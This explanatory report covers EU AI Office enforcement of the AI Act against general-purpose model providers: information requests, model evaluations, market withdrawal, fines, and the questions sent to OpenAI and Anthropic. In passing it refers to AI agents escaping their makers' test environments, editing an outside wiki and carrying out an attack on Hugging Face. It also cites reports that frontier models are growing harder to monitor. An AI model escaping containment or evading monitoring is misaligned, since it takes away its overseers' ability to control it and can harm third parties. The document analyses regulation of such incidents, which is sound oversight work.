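| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Requests in August and November |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | None announced |
| Article 93 | Require measures, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None announced |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider | None announced |

### From a letter to a fine

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents the provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. The rest of the article, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before a request. It also lets the scientific panel ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

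Documents can show whether a company assessed a risk, but they are much less useful for judging whether its tests were any good, so the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn which questions they asked and train the next version to answer them well.

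The Commission can appoint independent experts for this work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. A strict ban would probably leave few candidates, because the field is small and providers already hire outside evaluators.

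Article 93 lets the Commission require measures from a provider. In extreme cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to a breach. A company might challenge such an order in court. The specific legal bases the Commission cites for the regulation are the Act's provisions on evaluations and fines, so the company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators never granted.

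The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a company only if it intentionally or negligently breached the Act, failed to answer a request properly, disobeyed a measure or refused access for an evaluation.

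Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can see the Commission's file. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct at issue to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

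The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Recital 169 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*). The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over penalties, so it can change the amount of a fine as well as cancel it.

### What would the Commission have to prove?

To fine a company for failing to assess and mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission would have to show that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class and that the danger meets the definition in Article 3(65). It would also have to show that the company, intentionally or negligently, carried out an assessment or put in place safeguards that fell short of what Article 55 requires.

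The easiest case is a company that never assessed an obvious risk, because the Commission can ask for the assessment and the company won't have one. A 200-page assessment that the AI Office considers poor is harder to challenge. The Commission would need something to compare it with, such as a published test that the company ignored or a danger that every other provider had examined. The company can also argue that, because the duty is vague, it wasn't negligent to reject an interpretation that nobody had published. The Guidelines and the Code weaken that argument for the subjects they cover.

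An accident alone doesn't prove a breach. A company may have estimated a 2% yearly chance that an agent would escape, taken sensible precautions and been unlucky. Earlier warnings would be better evidence of a breach. OpenAI's agents were editing a German wiki in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew this and left its test environments as they were, the Commission would have a good argument for negligence. If OpenAI found out only later, the Commission would have to show that a careful company would have been watching its agents.

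Inadequate mitigation is probably the hardest failure to prove, because the Act sets no acceptable level of risk. The Commission can, however, judge a signatory by the company's own criteria. A company that wrote down a limit and then released a model above it would struggle to call its safeguards adequate. Awkwardly, this means precise criteria give the Commission more to use against a company than vague ones do.

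A current case under the DSA gives an idea of how the Commission argues. The Commission said in preliminary findings of 3 December 2026 that Meta had not properly analysed how likely and how severe the harm from scam advertisements was, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. It also pointed to evidence that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports. Under Article 55, the equivalent would be a series of Model Reports in which the same danger keeps appearing and the safeguards never improve.

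The comparison is limited because nobody can count the biological attacks that a weak filter might have allowed, as investigators could with millions of scam advertisements. Even with the advertisements as evidence, the Commission took more than two and a half years from opening proceedings to reach preliminary findings.

Procedural breaches are much easier to prove because the Commission would not have to show how large a risk is. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request for information. The first fine may well be for a false answer or for blocked access.

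### Signatories, xAI and Meta

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. xAI is therefore in the same position as OpenAI under Article 55, but it has to find its own way to comply with the Act's rules on documentation and copyright.

Fines under Article 101 are for breaches of the Act, so a signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code is not automatically liable for one. The Commission would still have to show that, by breaking the commitment, the company failed to do what Article 55 requires. That should be simple if a risk assessment is missing, but it might be impossible if an internal document was only a week late.

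None of the Code's commitments bind Meta, which gives it more freedom on paper. But under Article 55(2) it must show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. For cyber offence, for example, Meta would have to explain how it looked for the risk, why its tests were state of the art, how it decided that the remaining risk was tolerable, and what it does after release. A signatory can answer most of these questions by pointing to a measure in the Code, while Meta has to defend each choice on its merits.

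Its 2025 policy, which uses a test of what a model would "uniquely" enable, would not by itself satisfy Article 55, because the article has no exception for a provider whose rivals create the same danger.

In practice, the AI Office may expect almost the same from providers whether or not they signed the Code. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents providers and has seen the Office's work directly, but the phrase is a lawyer's summary, not an official position. If it is accurate, the Office expects more than the Act requires, because companies that declined to sign must comply with Article 55 but not with the Code.

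### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on the last weekend of the month.

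Accounts also differ on whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them legally binding. The confusion is understandable because "simple request" is a technical term elsewhere in the Act. For certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore one, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes the same rule in the Council's draft of the 2026 amendments.

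Requests about general-purpose models fall under Article 91, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply. The August requests were therefore binding regardless of their title, though the title may reflect the Commission's approach. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

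One set of requests dealt with copyright and went to more than 30 companies, including those that had not published a summary of their training data. The other dealt with safety and security and went to some, but not all, developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients.

### What the questions reveal

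The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations and how they monitor a model after its release. Anyone who has read the Code would expect these questions.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the aim on security was to stop humans or AI from stealing a model. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't mention a model copying itself out of the company. That idea comes from the Code, so the AI Office seems to be using the Code to add detail to the Act's general wording.

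The Commission seems to do the same with outside testing. ECO reports that Virkkunen, speaking in Lisbon in November, described the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it. The Code does require outside evaluation, with exceptions. The difference hardly matters for OpenAI, which signed the Code. Meta, which didn't, could fairly object that a Commissioner can't turn a voluntary commitment into law in an interview, though it would still have to show that its internal tests were as reliable as outside ones.

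Virkkunen also called monitoring after release an obligation. This claim has a firmer basis, since Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model, and a company can hardly assess those risks if it stops monitoring the model once it is released.

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. A Commission spokesperson said the office asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response to them, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (report summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

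These questions fit the view that an assessment is never finished. A company that left its estimates unchanged after a serious incident would have to explain why the incident did not affect them. The question about monitoring extends beyond any one company, because it concerns a safeguard that may be weakening across the whole industry.

The public descriptions of the AI Office's requests don't mention how companies set their limits for acceptable risk, or whether anyone had found a systemic risk to fundamental rights. The full requests are confidential, so they may have included these questions. But most of the known topics are fairly easy for an official to check, such as whether an outside evaluator got access. Deciding how much risk is too much is harder, and the AI Office may be leaving that for later.

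### Are there formal investigations?

The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI, though it may do so soon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported in December that the Commission was planning to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said on the record that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

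In October Euronews described the EU as "investigating" the two companies, which was true only in the everyday sense of the word. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Bloomberg dates the approach about the incidents to October, but Virkkunen's own account, which dates the specific questions to 6 November, is probably more reliable, because the topics she listed in October were those of the August requests.

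Formal proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine, but the Commission can ask more questions or evaluate a model without them. It could close the proceedings without a penalty and reopen them later, for example if a company had given misleading information or the systemic risks from its model had changed significantly.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would test whether Article 55 applies before a model is released. Timing is also a problem, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July and the Commission could not impose fines until August. A gap in the risk assessment that remained in August would be a safer basis for a fine than the attack itself.

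No revision of the Code has been announced either. A review would be due in July 2027 if the Commission followed the two-year schedule that the drafting chairs suggested.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team, probably the same unit, had 38 people and that another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. The whole AI Office had 145 staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

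This seems to be enough staff for a handful of thorough evaluations a year, but not for checking every release. If five people spent 20 business days, the Code's suggested minimum for most evaluations, on each of the four specified risks, one model would take 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's time. At that rate, 38 people could examine about 20 models a year if they did nothing else. But they also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and keep their methods up to date, and a specialist in viruses can't stand in for a specialist in hacking.

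The Commission also needs its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and it was still building them in September, etailment reports. Models escaped from their makers' test environments over the summer, so it would be unwise to start testing before the Commission's are ready.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint its members as evaluators without a public call, which could save weeks in an emergency. But the members are advisers rather than additional staff, and they can only alert the Commission to dangers they know of. Their best way to get confidential information is to ask the Commission to request it.

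Warnings may also come from inside the companies or from their customers. The Commission has set up a tool for whistleblowers, and an engineer who reports that a test was never run could save the AI Office months of work. Firms that build on a model can lodge formal complaints against its provider.

### How hard should it push?

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months (until early February 2027 at the latest) would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

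A second, more specific open letter in November argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. It came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

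The complaint is largely right. A company estimates its own training compute, chooses its tests, reports the results and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators check part of this, but the company usually selects them. But the Commission already has the power to verify these claims, and it needs staff and practice more than new law. For instance, to check a compute figure, it could request both the training records and the hardware logs, calculate the figure from each, and see whether the results agree.

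The Commission has said it wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and it has good reason to, because it depends on them for most of what it knows. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents themselves. If the first penalties are for companies that came forward, others may choose to examine their own records less carefully. The Commission could reduce this problem by setting lower fines for companies that disclose incidents promptly and higher fines for those that conceal them.

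A rushed decision could also fail in court, and losing the first case on Article 55 would weaken every later one. The Commission gives a similar reason for its slow work under the DSA, where it has made 20 preliminary findings of breach but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission also says it wants better services more than penalties, and it recently closed one case after Meta promised to make illegal content easier to report.

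Either side can cite that record. A promise to improve a reporting form is easy to check, and a platform can be corrected while people continue to use it. But a company that promises to control its next model better may release it before anyone has verified the promise. Officials also have a political reason to wait as well as a legal one, because Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law.

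An evaluation under Article 92 gives the Commission an option between friendly letters and a large fine, because it can evaluate a model without accusing anyone. It could pick one model and one risk, have its own experts repeat the company's most important tests, and compare the results with the Model Report. If they matched, the AI Office would have more reason to trust the company's other reports. If they didn't, it would have evidence it could use in court.
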